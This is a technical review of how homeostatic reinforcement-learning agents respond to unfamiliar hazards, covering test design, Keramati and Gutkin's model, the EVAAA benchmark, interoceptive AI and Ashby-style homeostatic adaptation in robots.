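A tester can measure what the agent does before its first contact with a hazard such as acid, what it does with its weights frozen after one sublethal contact, and how fast it relearns when learning continues. These measurements are easy to confuse because a good result in each looks like an agent avoiding the hazard.

Before the agent first touches the acid, the acid has not affected its reward. The tester can record how often the agent touches the pool, how close it comes and whether it turns back when the dissolving crate comes into view. These measurements are hard to interpret without the same ones for a harmless pool that looks equally strange. If the agent avoids both pools, it may only have novelty caution, which means avoiding anything unfamiliar, harmful or not. If it avoids only the acid, it has used the dissolving crate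 as a cue, although it could have learned to avoid dissolving crates without understanding what they imply for its own body.

An agent with frozen weights that backs away and rests after one sublethal contact with the acid may only be following its routine for burns. The tester can check whether it has connected the damage with the acid by restoring its integrity to 1.0 and offering it both pools again.

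An agent without memory is bound to fail this version. Once its body has healed, it receives the same observations as before the contact, so its fixed policy produces the same behaviour. This failure results from the agent's design and is not evidence of how it weighs threats it can perceive. An agent with memory could pass, provided the simulator does not clear that memory between the contact and the retest. The tester should also bring every agent into contact with the acid, because testing only those that walked into it on their own would leave out the most cautious ones.

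When learning continues, the tester can count the contacts, or measure the total damage, before the agent reliably avoids the acid. Avoidance alone is weak evidence because the drive-reduction reward penalizes every acid burn, so almost any competent learner will eventually stay away. Speed is more informative. It is better compared with that of an agent that can already walk and eat but has never suffered damage, since a newly created agent would also have to learn those skills.

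*NovGrid* includes related measures and illustrates them with a baseline experiment. Balloch and colleagues trained an agent for 500,000 steps to open a door with one of two keys, then changed which key worked. Before any adaptation, the agent scored 0.05, compared with 0 for an agent acting at random. After one further episode and one update of its weights, it scored 0.22. It needed about 300,000 more steps to level off at around 0.8. The score of 0.22 resembles the result of a test after a single contact, but the agent's weights had already been updated, so it doesn't show what a frozen network could have done.

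The names of such measures can also mislead. *NovGrid* defines resilience as the unadapted agent's advantage over a random one, so higher is better. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) uses the same word for a measure where higher is worse, the gap between the agent's best score before the change and its unadapted score afterwards.

If a hazard kills at first contact, researchers can measure only the agent's behaviour before contact. Mahajan and Seymour note that, for animals and machines alike, some mistakes are so severe that they rule out any further learning. Restarting the agent after each death doesn't help, because the hazard then becomes part of its training. If the hazard also gives no cue that it is dangerous, the agent has no information it could use to avoid it, so the test can't reveal a survival disposition at all.

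### Checking that the hazard was new

To show that a hazard was new, a tester needs a record of everything that happened to the agent in training. Boult and colleagues call this record the experience tensor, and they stress that it covers what the agent has been through, not what it remembers. Their definition of a new world state $\check w$ is that it differs by more than a threshold $\delta$ from every state $w$ in the record $E$:

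$$\min_{w\in E} D(w,\check w)>\delta$$

Here $D$ measures how different two states are. The tester has to choose both $D$ and $\delta$, and should do so before seeing the results, because under a strict enough measure every state counts as new.

The tester should apply this check separately to the hazard's appearance, its effect and the internal states it causes. For appearance, the tester looks for the training images most similar to the acid. If those images show green food, an agent that walks into the acid may be looking for food. For effect, the tester lists every event that lowered tissue integrity in training, along with its cause, size and speed. The tester can then confirm the difference by running the training and test simulators from the same state with the same action, much as Boult and colleagues compare their cart in two worlds. If a step onto the green patch leaves integrity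 at 1.0 in one simulator and 0.7 in the other, the effect is new.

Checking which internal states the agent has already been in often changes what a tester can claim. The acid may be absent from the training record, but fire may have lowered the agent's integrity to 0.7 hundreds of times. If the agent then retreats after touching the acid, it is responding to a familiar state in a familiar way. Combinations of states also matter, because an agent may have been injured often and hungry often, but never both at once.

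The record of what the agent met has to cover all of training, including early random exploration and any stages the designer dropped from the final environment. The learning algorithm's own memory is not enough. Kenton and colleagues trained their grid agents for a million episodes with a store that held 10,000 entries, so searching it at the end would have missed nearly everything. Choosing which agent to report can also leak information about the hazard. If a designer trains fifty agents, tests them all on acid and publishes the one that avoided it, the designer has selected that agent for avoiding acid, even though it never met acid in training.

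## Can an agent avoid lethal internal states without visiting them?

In a passage titled "Stepping back from the brink", Keramati and Gutkin argue that even an agent with no knowledge will learn to stay away from extreme internal states. If they are right, a training record in which an agent never came near a lethal temperature is not enough to conclude that the agent knows such temperatures are dangerous.

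Keramati and Gutkin's proof compares paths through the space of internal states, and a referee objected that some of these paths are impossible. An animal whose body reaches 45°C can never return to 37°C, so it can't learn from the experience. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin added a passage saying that in their model animals learn to avoid such states "even without experiencing them directly". A later paper from Gutkin's group, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), repeats the claim as an established result.

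### A random walk with penalties

The simulated agent has one internal variable, with a set point of 0, and two actions, which raise or lower the variable by one unit. It learns a separate value for each action at each level. These values all start at 0, so the agent moves at random at first. The probability of making the same move $z$ times in a row is then $2^{-z}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten moves, so the agent will probably turn back before it gets far. When it returns to a level where it once stepped outward, it is less likely to step outward again, because that step brought a penalty.

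Suppose the drive is the distance from the set point, so every outward step carries a penalty of 1. With Keramati and Gutkin's learning rate of 0.4, the first outward step from level 30 lowers the value of that action from 0 to −0.4. Suppose also that the agent chooses by softmax, a common rule that makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is its learned value. If the agent hasn't yet tried the inward step from 30, the chance of another outward step there falls from 50% to 40%. Further penalties for outward steps, and rewards for inward ones, reduce it more.

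Keramati and Gutkin started one agent at 30, and it never went beyond 40 in a million moves. They also ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 moves each from the same starting point. The average level converged to the set point, and the largest deviation any agent reached was 61.

They then started agents at the set point and changed the exploration rate from 0.05 to 0.03, made the drive equal to plain distance, and set the discount factor to 0 and to 1. These changes affected how quickly the agents settled and which levels they visited most, but the agents still avoided drastic deviations.

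### What keeps the agent away from the edge

The formula $2^{-z}$ explains less than it seems to. In a million random moves, an agent would make about 500 separate runs of ten or more outward steps, and it could also drift outward without any long run. After 1,500 random moves, an agent would typically be about 39 units from its start, and the furthest of 100,000 such agents would be roughly 200 units from the set point. The learning agents' maximum of 61 is much lower, so the penalties are the main reason they stay near the set point.

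Those penalties don't depend on the agent having learned anything about the extremes. An agent with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to anything after its next step, but it still stayed close to the set point. It must have done so because the next outward step was bad, not because it was avoiding a distant danger. The run with a discount factor of 1 supports the same reading. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that high reward means small deviations fails without discounting, but the agent still stayed within a limited range.

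The agent that never went beyond 40 has learned nothing about level 80, so its values there are still 0 for both actions. If a tester sets its internal variable to 80, stops all further learning and makes 100 the lethal level, the agent moves at random between 41 and 99. It has a two-in-three chance of dying before it reaches 40, where its learned values could guide it back to its set point. An agent that had learned that large deviations are dangerous would move straight back toward the set point from 80.

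Keramati and Gutkin describe the limit on the agents' wandering as a boundary, but 40 was only the furthest point reached in one run. Under a rule like softmax, an outward step always has some probability, so an agent could reach any level. The simulation also had no lethal level, so the agent that reached 61 could return, which the referee said an overheated animal can't do. If 60 had been lethal, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died.

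### One large step

The drive-reduction theory allows an outcome to change the body's state by any amount, and the one-unit limit is specific to this simulation. Suppose the agent starts at 30, dies at 60, and has a third action in addition to the two small steps, a leap that raises its level by 50. All three actions start with a value of 0, so the agent is equally likely to choose any of them first. With only the small steps, 30 outward moves in a row would kill it, which has a probability of about one in a billion. With the leap, it has a one-in-three chance of dying on its first move.

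If it survives that move, the danger remains. Because the agent learns separate values at each level, it has no information about the leap whenever it arrives at a new one. The leap is fatal from every level between 10 and 30, and the agent has to pass through all 21 of them on its way to safety. At each first visit it has at most a two-in-three chance of surviving, so its chance of getting below 10 is no better than

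$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{21}\approx 0.0002$$

or one in 5,000. If the designer restarts the agent after each death and keeps its learned values, it will eventually stop leaping, but by then it has experienced the lethal state many times.

Large swings are easier to learn to avoid when the agent can survive them. In another of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent chose between two compartments with the same average supply of energy, one steady and one variable. By experiencing both, it learned to prefer the steady one, because rare large deviations raised its drive more than frequent small ones.

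A low starting value makes an action look bad until experience shows otherwise. Mahajan and Seymour describe animals' fear of novel things as a low starting value of this kind. Low starting values protect the agent on its first move at a new level only if the designer sets the leap lower than the other two actions. If all three start equally low, the agent has no reason to prefer a small step to the leap. Setting the leap lower may be sensible, but the knowledge then comes from the designer (or, in animals, from evolution) and not from the agent's own learning. Mahajan and Seymour warn that such built-in knowledge can also overgeneralise when the context changes.

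### Bodies that run down by themselves

Keramati and Gutkin say only that their agent avoids experiencing extremes "voluntarily", and they let it change its internal state freely. But an animal that does nothing gets hungry. If energy falls by one unit per step until the agent finds food, the probability of 30 outward steps in a row rises from one in a billion to the probability of not finding food within 30 steps, which for a naive agent may be close to 1.

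The penalties also no longer guide the agent back to a healthy internal state. In the original simulation, one of the two actions always improved the agent's state. A starving agent in an empty field loses energy whatever it does, so every action it tries gets a negative value. Any action it hasn't tried still has a value of 0, so it looks better than those it has. This helps the agent find food by making it explore, but it makes jumping into a frozen lake look just as good if the agent has never tried it.

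*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* takes up this limitation of the 2014 model, in which an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. Its mathematical framework lets the body change continuously, even when the agent takes no action. The reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive falls. If $J$ is the discounted total of all future drive, integration by parts gives the agent's value as

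$$V = D + \ln(\gamma)\,J$$

where $D$ is the present drive. Here $\ln(\gamma)$, which is also negative, takes the place of $-(1-\gamma)$ in the step-by-step proof, so the link between reward and stability holds for a body that runs down by itself.

The derivation assumes that the internal state changes continuously. A sudden loss of 50 units has no rate of change at the moment it happens, so the reward formula would leave it out unless the designer added it separately. The derivation also assumes that the variables stay within bounds and that the agent lives forever. It shows which behavior is best, but not whether an agent can learn it without first passing through lethal states.

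Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, simulated an agent with such a body in a small square world with two resources at fixed places. The agent started with very little of either resource in its body. As it explored, both internal levels fell to zero and then below it, a condition the researchers call a "shock state", but the run continued. After about 3,000 iterations the agent had learned where the resources were, and neither level fell below 1 again.

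In this experiment, the agent learned to regulate its body after going through an extreme deviation. If zero had been a lethal level, the agent would have died before it learned. Laurencon and colleagues point out that an earlier foraging experiment ended an episode when the internal state strayed too far, and they present having no such limit as a difference in their own design.

Their agent also took 30% of its actions at random throughout its life. In a world with a lethal leap, this would be dangerous however much the agent had learned. If the leap were one of ten equally likely random choices, the agent would have at least a 3% chance of taking it at each step and a 95% chance of taking it within 100 steps.

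Small movements could also sometimes limit what the agent could do next. It could no longer walk once its muscle fatigue passed a threshold. When its sleep fatigue was high enough, it could only sleep, and each sleep lasted at least 1,000 time steps while its internal resources kept running down. A single decision to keep walking could therefore commit the agent to a long decline it couldn't interrupt.

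### Damage that comes late or can't heal

An early penalty protects the agent only if it arrives before the agent has done itself serious harm. Suppose an agent eats one sweet berry per step. Each berry eases its hunger and brings a reward, but also causes 5 units of damage after a delay of 20 steps. By the time the first damage appears, the agent has eaten 20 berries and has 100 units of damage on the way. If 60 units are lethal, it will die even if it never eats another berry.

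Keramati and Gutkin's theory can account for some delayed effects. In their simulation of rats that learn to prepare for an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, they score each action by the discounted changes in drive over the following 24 hours, so damage that appeared later would not count against the action that caused it. They also suggest that animals judge food by its taste before they digest it. They note that their proof then holds only if the taste gives an unbiased estimate of the food's real effect, which it would not for a sweet, slow poison.

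Irreversible changes cause a different problem, because the drive doesn't mark where recovery becomes impossible. Suppose an overheated body can still cool itself at a deviation of 40 but keeps heating up on its own from 41 onward. If the drive is simply the size of the deviation, the step from 40 to 41 raises it by 1, the same as the step from 10 to 11. The agent could learn that the later step is much worse only by taking it and experiencing what follows.

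Sometimes an agent even has to move away from its normal internal state to survive. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which raises body temperature above normal and helps the body fight an infection. An agent with enough experience could learn that a short deviation prevents a longer one. A naive agent that turns back at the first penalty might never learn this.

### What a neural network adds

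Keramati and Gutkin say that their result extends to several internal variables. But storing a separate value for every internal state becomes impractical as variables are added, because four variables with 81 levels each, from −40 to 40, have about 43 million combinations. Most agents therefore use a neural network, which might learn that deviations of 10, 20 and 30 are increasingly bad and continue the trend to 80.

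The trend that the network would continue depends on which quantity it has learned. Under drive-reduction reward, a bad internal state can have a high value because the agent expects rewards for recovering from it. Suppose again that the drive is the distance from the set point and that the agent returns by one unit per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 0 at the set point, 6.5 at a deviation of 10 and 9.9 at a deviation of 40. A network that continued this curve would give level 80 a value of about 10. That estimate is correct if the agent can recover from 80, but badly wrong if 80 is lethal, because no recovery will follow.

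Laurencon and colleagues' network estimates the total future drive, and its estimate could be far too low at deviations it never met in training. In the same example, the discounted total is about 300 at a deviation of 40 and 700 at 80. The network uses sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs. If it had trained only on deviations up to 40, its estimate might level off not far above 300, and it would then rate 80 as hardly worse than 40. Another network could fit the same training data equally well, but its estimate could keep rising beyond 40 or even fall.

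Laurencon and colleagues' agent has some protection against a bad estimate because its designers built in the drive function, so it can calculate that the drive at 80 is twice the drive at 40. But it learns the effects of its actions with a second network. Before the first leap, that network might predict a change of 50 units, 1 unit, or none.

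## How do homeostatic agents do in survival tasks they have not seen?

Homeostatic agents do much worse than people in new survival tasks, at least in *EVAAA*, a 3D world where agents regulate satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue integrity. The agents trained in a series of increasingly difficult environments and were then tested in separate ones, with the same body.

### Body, senses and reward

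Each internal variable changes gradually over time and also in jumps, for example when the agent eats. At every step the agent can move forward, turn left, turn right, eat or do nothing.

The agent receives its four internal variables directly as numbers. It sees the world through a first-person colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Its sense of smell consists of ten numbers that combine the odours of nearby resources. An object two metres away counts five times as much as the same object at ten metres. A three-by-three grid of sensors measures the temperature around the agent. To detect collisions, the simulator sends out 100 rays in all directions and condenses the results into ten yes-or-no readings.

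These senses determine which new dangers the agent could notice in time. The temperature sensors could reveal an unfamiliar hot object before the agent touches it. A predator is harder to detect because only resources have a smell and the camera doesn't show what is behind the agent. If a predator comes from behind, the agent may detect it only through the collision rays or the first attack.

The main definition of the reward is drive reduction, where the drive is based on squared deviations from the set points. An appendix also defines the reward as minus the agent's distance from its set points, with each deviation divided by the largest allowed for that variable, so an agent halfway to freezing gets the same penalty as one halfway to starving. Both formulas favour a stable body, but they can differ in whether staying alive earns more reward than dying, which matters for one of the test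 results below.

### Which dangers were new?

Level 1 of the training is an open field with resources. Level 2 adds bonfires, rocks and bushes as obstacles, along with landmarks that indicate where resources are. Level 3 partly encloses the terrain with walls. In its second stage, Level 3-2, all the food appears in one region, chosen at random each episode, so the agent has to search for it. Level 4 adds a predator that rests, searches, chases and attacks, and a day-night cycle that affects visibility, temperature and the predator's activity.

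The researchers then tested the agents on seven tasks. The table compares the danger in each task with what an agent would have met by the end of each training level.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Was the danger new? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-resource choice | Go to the resource its body needs more | No, every level involves shortages |
| Collision avoidance | Move around without hitting obstacles | Yes after Level 1, no after Level 2 or higher |
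| Risk-taking | Weigh a resource against physical damage | Possibly after Level 1, which has no obstacles; probably not after Level 2 or higher |
| Y-maze | Find its way through a branching maze | No, only the layout was new |
| Goal manipulation | Change its goal after a sudden shift in its internal variables | The sudden shift may have been new, but not the shortage it caused |
| Multi-goal planning | Plan for several needs | No |
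| Predator with day and night | Stay alive while a predator is about | Yes after Levels 1 to 3, no after Level 4 |

The predator test is the only one in which an agent that has completed Level 3 faces a hazard it has clearly not met. In the same test, an agent that has completed Level 4 faces a known threat in a new layout. The two agents are hard to compare because Level 4 introduces the predator and the night together. If an agent from Level 3 dies in the predator test, it may have failed to recognise the predator as dangerous, failed to see it in the dark, or died of cold.

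The scoring also treats different kinds of failure alike. Depending on the task, an agent succeeds if it reaches a resource within a limited number of steps or if it survives the whole episode. If the goal is to reach the resource, an agent that stays away because the danger is too great scores the same as one that gets lost. If the goal is to survive, an agent that escapes the predator and later dies of thirst scores the same as one that walked straight up to the predator. A success rate alone therefore can't show whether an agent tried to avoid a threat before first contact.

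### How the agents did

The researchers compared three learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest value. PPO adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely when their results are better than expected. DreamerV3 has a memory and learns a world model, which it uses for planning. The researchers trained each algorithm in two ways, either taking it through the levels in order (a curriculum) or starting it on a harder level. Eight people also completed the training and test tasks.

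DreamerV3 survived longest at every training level. DQN learned faster on Level 1-1, the first and easiest stage, but neither DQN nor PPO could survive on any later level. On the complex levels, all three algorithms did better with the curriculum than with direct training. But performance still fell sharply after Level 3-2, so agents that had encountered the predator in training had not necessarily learned to survive around it.

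In the new tasks, the eight people succeeded almost every time and far outperformed every agent. DreamerV3 was the best algorithm, but its results were uneven, and training at a harder level did not steadily improve them. This was true even in two-resource choice and collision avoidance, which the researchers classed as tests of basic regulation.

The collision result is more surprising. Only agents from Level 2 onward had trained among obstacles, so they should have done clearly better than Level 1 agents if experience with a hazard taught agents to avoid it wherever it appeared. They did not consistently do better, which suggests that the agents had trouble even with dangers they already knew. Failure in the predator test is therefore weak evidence that they had no concern for *unfamiliar* dangers in particular.

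Several things could explain why harder training did not help more, and none of them requires the agent to have stopped valuing its body. An agent that dies early at a difficult level gets less practice at whatever comes later in an episode. Learning to search between walls may also replace habits that worked in an open field. Or the agent may have learned ways of moving, such as following a wall, that suit one layout but are useless in another.

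People succeeded at the tasks almost every time, which they could not have done without some usable warning of danger. The information limit described earlier therefore can't explain the agents' failures in general. But people also have knowledge from outside the training levels. They already know that fire burns, that walls block the way and that an animal running at them may attack. Their scores show that the tasks are possible with that knowledge, but not how well an agent could do with only its training.

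### What happened without each sense

Some agents were trained with one sense missing. Those without vision, or without readings of their internal variables, failed completely. Temperature sensing and collision detection mattered more than smell, both in training and in the new tasks.

It makes sense that interoception was essential, because an agent that can't tell whether it is hungry or thirsty has no basis for choosing between food and water, even if its reward depends on both. But this doesn't show that the agent would respond to a new threat. Its internal readings may help only because it has learned to go to blue objects when hydration is low and red ones when satiation is low. The result also concerns learning without a sense, which is different from losing one after training. An agent that has never had vision may develop other ways of finding food, while one that suddenly goes blind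 has to rely on habits that depended on seeing.

When choosing between two resources, some agents trained at Level 1-2 or higher first headed for the wrong one and then detoured to the right one. This suggests that they could correct a poor choice within a single episode rather than continuing to the first thing they saw. Correcting a choice between two familiar resources is still much easier than working out that an unfamiliar object is dangerous.

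### Agents that ended their own episodes

In the Y-maze, agents trained on Level 3-2 sometimes ended their own episodes. In training, they had learned to do this when they could not find food. The food in Level 3-2 moves to a different region in each episode, so a long search could easily fail.

Whether this was a mistake depends on the reward. Suppose the drive is the normalised distance from the set points, and the agent dies when it reaches 1. The agent's drive is 0.5, and there is no food. It can starve slowly, with its drive rising by 0.01 per step for 50 steps, or die in the next step. The totals below use a discount factor of 0.99.

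| Reward | Starving over 50 steps | Dying in the next step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drive reduction | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Minus the drive | −29.0 | −1.0 |

Under drive reduction, an agent that can't prevent its death should still delay it, because discounting makes later losses count for less. The appendix's formula, minus the distance from the set points, instead favours dying at once, which would explain why the agents ended their episodes if they were trained on it. If they were trained on drive reduction, the behaviour needs a different explanation, such as poor value estimates or a mistake in how training handled the restart. For example, if the learning algorithm wrongly credited the last action of one episode with rewards from the next, it could teach the agent to restart whenever food was hard to find, because a new episode gives it another chance to find some.

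In either case, the agents' habit of ending their lives early transferred to a maze they had not trained in. This is hard to reconcile with a general survival disposition, at least in agents that can't find food. We can't infer from this how the same agents would respond to a predator while well fed, since an agent might avoid danger when its prospects are good and give up when they are poor.

### Perception, planning or no concern for survival?

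Poor perception probably accounts for some of the failures. A distant predator occupies few pixels in a 64-by-64 image, and an agent that doesn't notice a rock can't avoid it, however much it values its body. The agents depended heavily on that image and failed completely without vision. DQN and PPO couldn't even survive past the easiest training stage, so their failures in the new tasks are weak evidence of how they valued unfamiliar threats.

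The need to plan and remember better explains much of DreamerV3's difficulty. In the Y-maze, an agent has to remember where it has already been. In Level 3-2, it has to search for food while its reserves run down, and leave enough energy for the places it hasn't tried. DreamerV3 could plan and remember, so its advantage over the other two algorithms fits this explanation, as does the steep fall in performance once training became harder. However, the three algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the world model.

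An agent from Level 3 has never seen a predator attack, so its world model might predict that a predator will stay where it is, like a rock. If the agent then stands still while the predator approaches, an observer could mistake its bad prediction for indifference to being attacked.

The best evidence for a lack of concern is the self-termination in the Y-maze, because those agents had learned to do something that shortened their lives. But this evidence depends on the reward formula, and it comes from a task without a new hazard. Together, the results show that the agents were not generally good at surviving in new places, but not whether they would have avoided a hazard they had not met in training if they had recognised it and could escape.

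### Internal state as a constant guide

*Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, from the group that built *EVAAA*, gives a broader theory of why internal variables should help agents adapt. It appeared as a preprint in 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it on August 26, 2026. The paper proposes "interoceptive AI", in which an agent's internal state is a context for everything it learns and does, as well as a source of reward. The press release on AlphaGalileo calls internal state a "universal and valuable context" because the agent's body is always there, while objects and places in the outside world can change their meaning or disappear.

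Standard reinforcement learning usually assumes that the rules of the environment and the reward stay fixed, which is often false outside a laboratory. Interoceptive AI formally splits the state of the world into an external part, which can change, and an internal part, which remains relatively stable. If a homeostatic agent moves from a forest to a desert, it has to learn new ways to find water, but low hydration still means that it needs to drink.

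There is good reason to expect internal variables to help after an injury. A burn lowers tissue integrity in any environment, so an agent could learn a general rule to withdraw when its integrity falls. But the integrity reading gives no warning before the first burn. The proposed robots would also learn from harm that has already happened. For example, a robot might put less stress on a damaged part or avoid routes where it had collided with something.

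*EVAAA* offers a partial test of the idea, because the body stayed the same while the surroundings changed. DreamerV3 had the same body to guide it in every task, but its transfer was still uneven. This doesn't refute the theory, since the internal readings were just some of the inputs to a standard algorithm. The researchers want internal state to change how the network itself works, much as brain chemicals do in animals. For example, an agent's condition might make it more sensitive to certain signals or change how fast it learns.

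The researchers suggest that stable internal signals could help stop new learning from overwriting old skills by helping to select different parts of a network for different circumstances. If forgetting was one reason harder training gave uneven results, this might help an agent keep what it learned at Level 1 while it trained at Level 4. The researchers base this idea on related work on neural networks and don't test it in a homeostatic agent.

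Another use is deciding when to explore. Designers often give agents a bonus for finding something new, but an agent with this bonus may never stop exploring in a world that keeps changing. The researchers point out that a hungry animal tends to rely on food sources it knows, while a well-fed one is freer to explore. An artificial agent that did the same would meet most new hazards in good condition, when it could best survive a mistake. But it might keep returning to a familiar food source that had become dangerous.

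Hunger can also make an animal less cautious. The preprint describes how starvation makes fruit flies more sensitive to food odours and suppresses some of their aversive responses. This may be worth the risk for a starving fly, but it means that letting the body influence behaviour won't always make an agent avoid threats more strongly.

The review *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a "temperature" setting, $\tau$, that controls how random an agent's choices are. In this framework, the designer decides whether worsening internal variables lower or raise $\tau$. In conservative regulation they lower it, so the agent sticks more closely to actions it already values. In active search they raise it, so the agent tries other options more often. Suppose a familiar action has a value $Q$ of 1, an untried one has a value of 0, and the agent chooses in proportion to $e^{Q/\tau}$. It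 then picks the familiar action 98% of the time at $\tau = 0.25$, 73% at $\tau = 1$, and 56% at $\tau = 4$.

Neither setting always protects the agent from a hazard it hasn't met. Conservative regulation makes a damaged agent more likely to stay on a familiar path, even if that path now leads through acid, while active search makes it more likely to try a new action, even if that action is stepping into the acid. The setting changes how much the agent relies on its learned values, but it can't correct wrong ones.

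The researchers behind interoceptive AI call their framework a simplified abstraction of a living body and caution against taking internal regulation as evidence of consciousness, according to AlphaGalileo. Sungwoo Lee, the first author, plans to study how bodily damage affects an agent's attention and planning. That work could help explain what an agent learns from a new injury, which survival scores do not show.

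### Other survival worlds

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) uses *ForageWorld*, another simulated world in which an agent's reward depends on its body, to study whether model-free agents learn to plan. The agent must maintain its health, food, drink and energy, and it receives a positive reward only while all four are above half of their maximum. The researchers report that this objective correlates strongly with survival time. The objective also gives the agent a reason to keep some reserves without filling every variable to its maximum.

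Under this reward, a healthy agent has the most to lose by dying, whereas under drive reduction it has the least. Suppose the reward is 1 per step while all four variables are above half and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless healthy life is worth 100, and a death with no added reward or penalty is worth 0. The weakness is that an agent with 40% of its energy and one with 5% both receive 0, so the agent has to learn from how often it recovers that 5% is much closer to death.

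*ForageWorld* places its water sources by an algorithm, so an agent may have to find water in places it has not seen. Success at this would be evidence of good navigation and foraging, but not of the ability to avoid new threats. The researchers also record the agent's neural activity, its actions and the state of the environment at every step, which is more useful for studying unmet hazards. If they recorded the same data in a test with a new predator, they could check whether the agent's neural activity reflected the predator before the agent failed to run away. This would help distinguish poor perception from poor planning or a low value placed on survival.

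*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional reinforcement-learning agents with real mice in a maze where both had to avoid a predator. The agents readily risked "death" for small gains in efficiency, while the mice assessed and avoided risks in more sophisticated ways. The researchers describe the agents as lacking a self-preservation instinct.

The difference may come partly from how much they lost by dying. If an agent loses 0.01 for each step and 1 for being caught, a shortcut that saves ten steps is worth an added risk of up to 10%, so an agent that takes it may have predicted the danger accurately. A mouse that is caught loses the rest of its life, and evolution has shaped its response to predators over millions of years. The study does not test homeostatic reward, but it shows why a comparison with animals should account for how much the agent loses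 by dying as well as how well it predicts danger.

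## What happens when the agent's body or the effects of objects change?

A homeostatic agent can be in danger even among familiar objects if their effects or its own body change. A berry that used to restore energy may start to drain it, or a damaged leg may make the agent veer sideways when it tries to step forward. The agent then has to find out that something it learned in training is no longer true. Researchers built machines to handle this kind of problem decades before homeostatic reinforcement learning existed.

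### Ashby's homeostat

In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own settings whenever it became unstable. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position controlled the currents that pushed on the other magnets. Ashby treated the magnets' positions as essential variables, his term for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to stay alive. A unit kept its settings while its magnet stayed near the centre. If the magnet swung too far, a switch moved to another of 25 random settings, and kept moving until one brought the magnet back. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations.

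Ashby called this kind of adaptation ultrastability. It needs two feedback loops, a fast one that pushes a variable back toward the centre and a slow one that changes the fast one when the fast one fails. A homeostatic agent with frozen weights has a fast loop, because its policy responds to interoception, but no slow loop unless its memory provides one.

The homeostat could recover from changes nobody had foreseen because its random search did not depend on what had gone wrong. But random search can take a long time. If one setting in ten is stable, a single unit needs ten tries on average. A system with 20 parts, each with an even chance of being right, needs about a million tries if all the parts must be right at once.

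The homeostat's magnets could stay at their limits while the switches turned, but an animal dies if its temperature leaves its viability bounds. To save the animal, the slow loop has to start at a warning limit inside those bounds. Suppose the warning limit is 0.4 from the set point, the lethal bound is at 1, and each failed setting moves the temperature another 0.1 toward that bound, so that the sixth failure is fatal. If one setting in ten works, the chance of finding one within six tries is $1-0.9^6$, or 47%.

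### Robots with left and right swapped

Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) applied Ashby's ideas to simulated robots. Each robot was controlled by a neural network and had to move toward a series of lights. Each neuron had a range of normal activity, and its connections became easier to change when its activity left that range. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce robots that kept reaching the lights while their neurons stayed within range.

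Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. At first they could no longer approach the lights, and in most cases this also pushed their neurons out of range, which set off changes in the connections. After a long period of poor performance, the robots adapted and moved toward the lights again. They also eventually adapted to radical changes in the strength of their motors and sensors.

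The robots adapted to a change they had not been selected to handle, and no reward guided the adaptation. They had evolved a rule for changing their connections, and the rule kept operating during the test. Freezing the weights would have switched the rule off and prevented the recovery. The length of the recovery also matters, because a robot that depended on light for energy would have had to survive until it recovered.

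The recovery also depended on bad behaviour disturbing the neurons. A robot could drive in circles far from any light while every neuron stayed within its normal range, so nothing would prompt it to change. Selecting robots whose neurons are stable when they succeed doesn't rule this out, because their neurons might be just as stable when they fail. Researchers later also selected for neurons that became unstable whenever a robot was not doing what it should. These controllers adapted much better to changes in the robot's body that they had never experienced.

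Stable neurons don't guarantee good behaviour in animals' neural circuits either. Stolting and Beer (2025) studied models of a crustacean circuit that produces a three-phase rhythm in *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*. They optimised 100 small networks to produce the rhythm, then let a homeostatic mechanism adjust two parameters in each according to the neurons' average activity. Such a mechanism can return every neuron to its normal average without restoring the neurons' firing order. The rhythm returned only when the mechanism happened to settle on parameters that produced it.

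*Applying homeostatic neural controller to multi-legged robot and adaptivity to novel disruptions* (2015) notes that earlier studies had used homeostatic neural controllers only on wheeled robots, which steer by adjusting the output of their wheel motors. It applied one to robots with several legs, which are harder to control because they have many more movements to coordinate. In *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots*, Baldini (2026) argues that robots remain largely in factories and other controlled settings because they can't handle unexpected situations, and studies how they could modify their behaviour while running.

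### When the old correction does harm

Swapping left and right turns a robot's corrections into errors. If the light is slightly to the left, the robot turns right, so the light is now further to the left and the robot turns right even harder. The same thing can happen inside the body. Suppose that an agent with an energy deficit $d$ eats enough berries to remove a fraction $k$ of the deficit at each step. Let $g$ be the effect of a berry compared with its effect in training, so that $g=1$ means no change and $g=-1$ means that berries now drain as much energy as they used to supply. The deficit after one step is

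$$d_{t+1}=(1-gk)\,d_t$$

The table shows an agent with $k=0.5$ and a starting deficit of 0.2. The agent dies if its energy is more than 1 above or below the set point. A negative deficit means it has eaten too much.

| Effect of a berry | $g$ | Deficit after 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | Recovers |
| Half as strong | 0.5 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.06 | Recovers more slowly |
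| Five times as strong | 5 | −0.30, 0.45, −0.68, 1.01 | Overshoots and dies |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.68, 1.01 | Dies |

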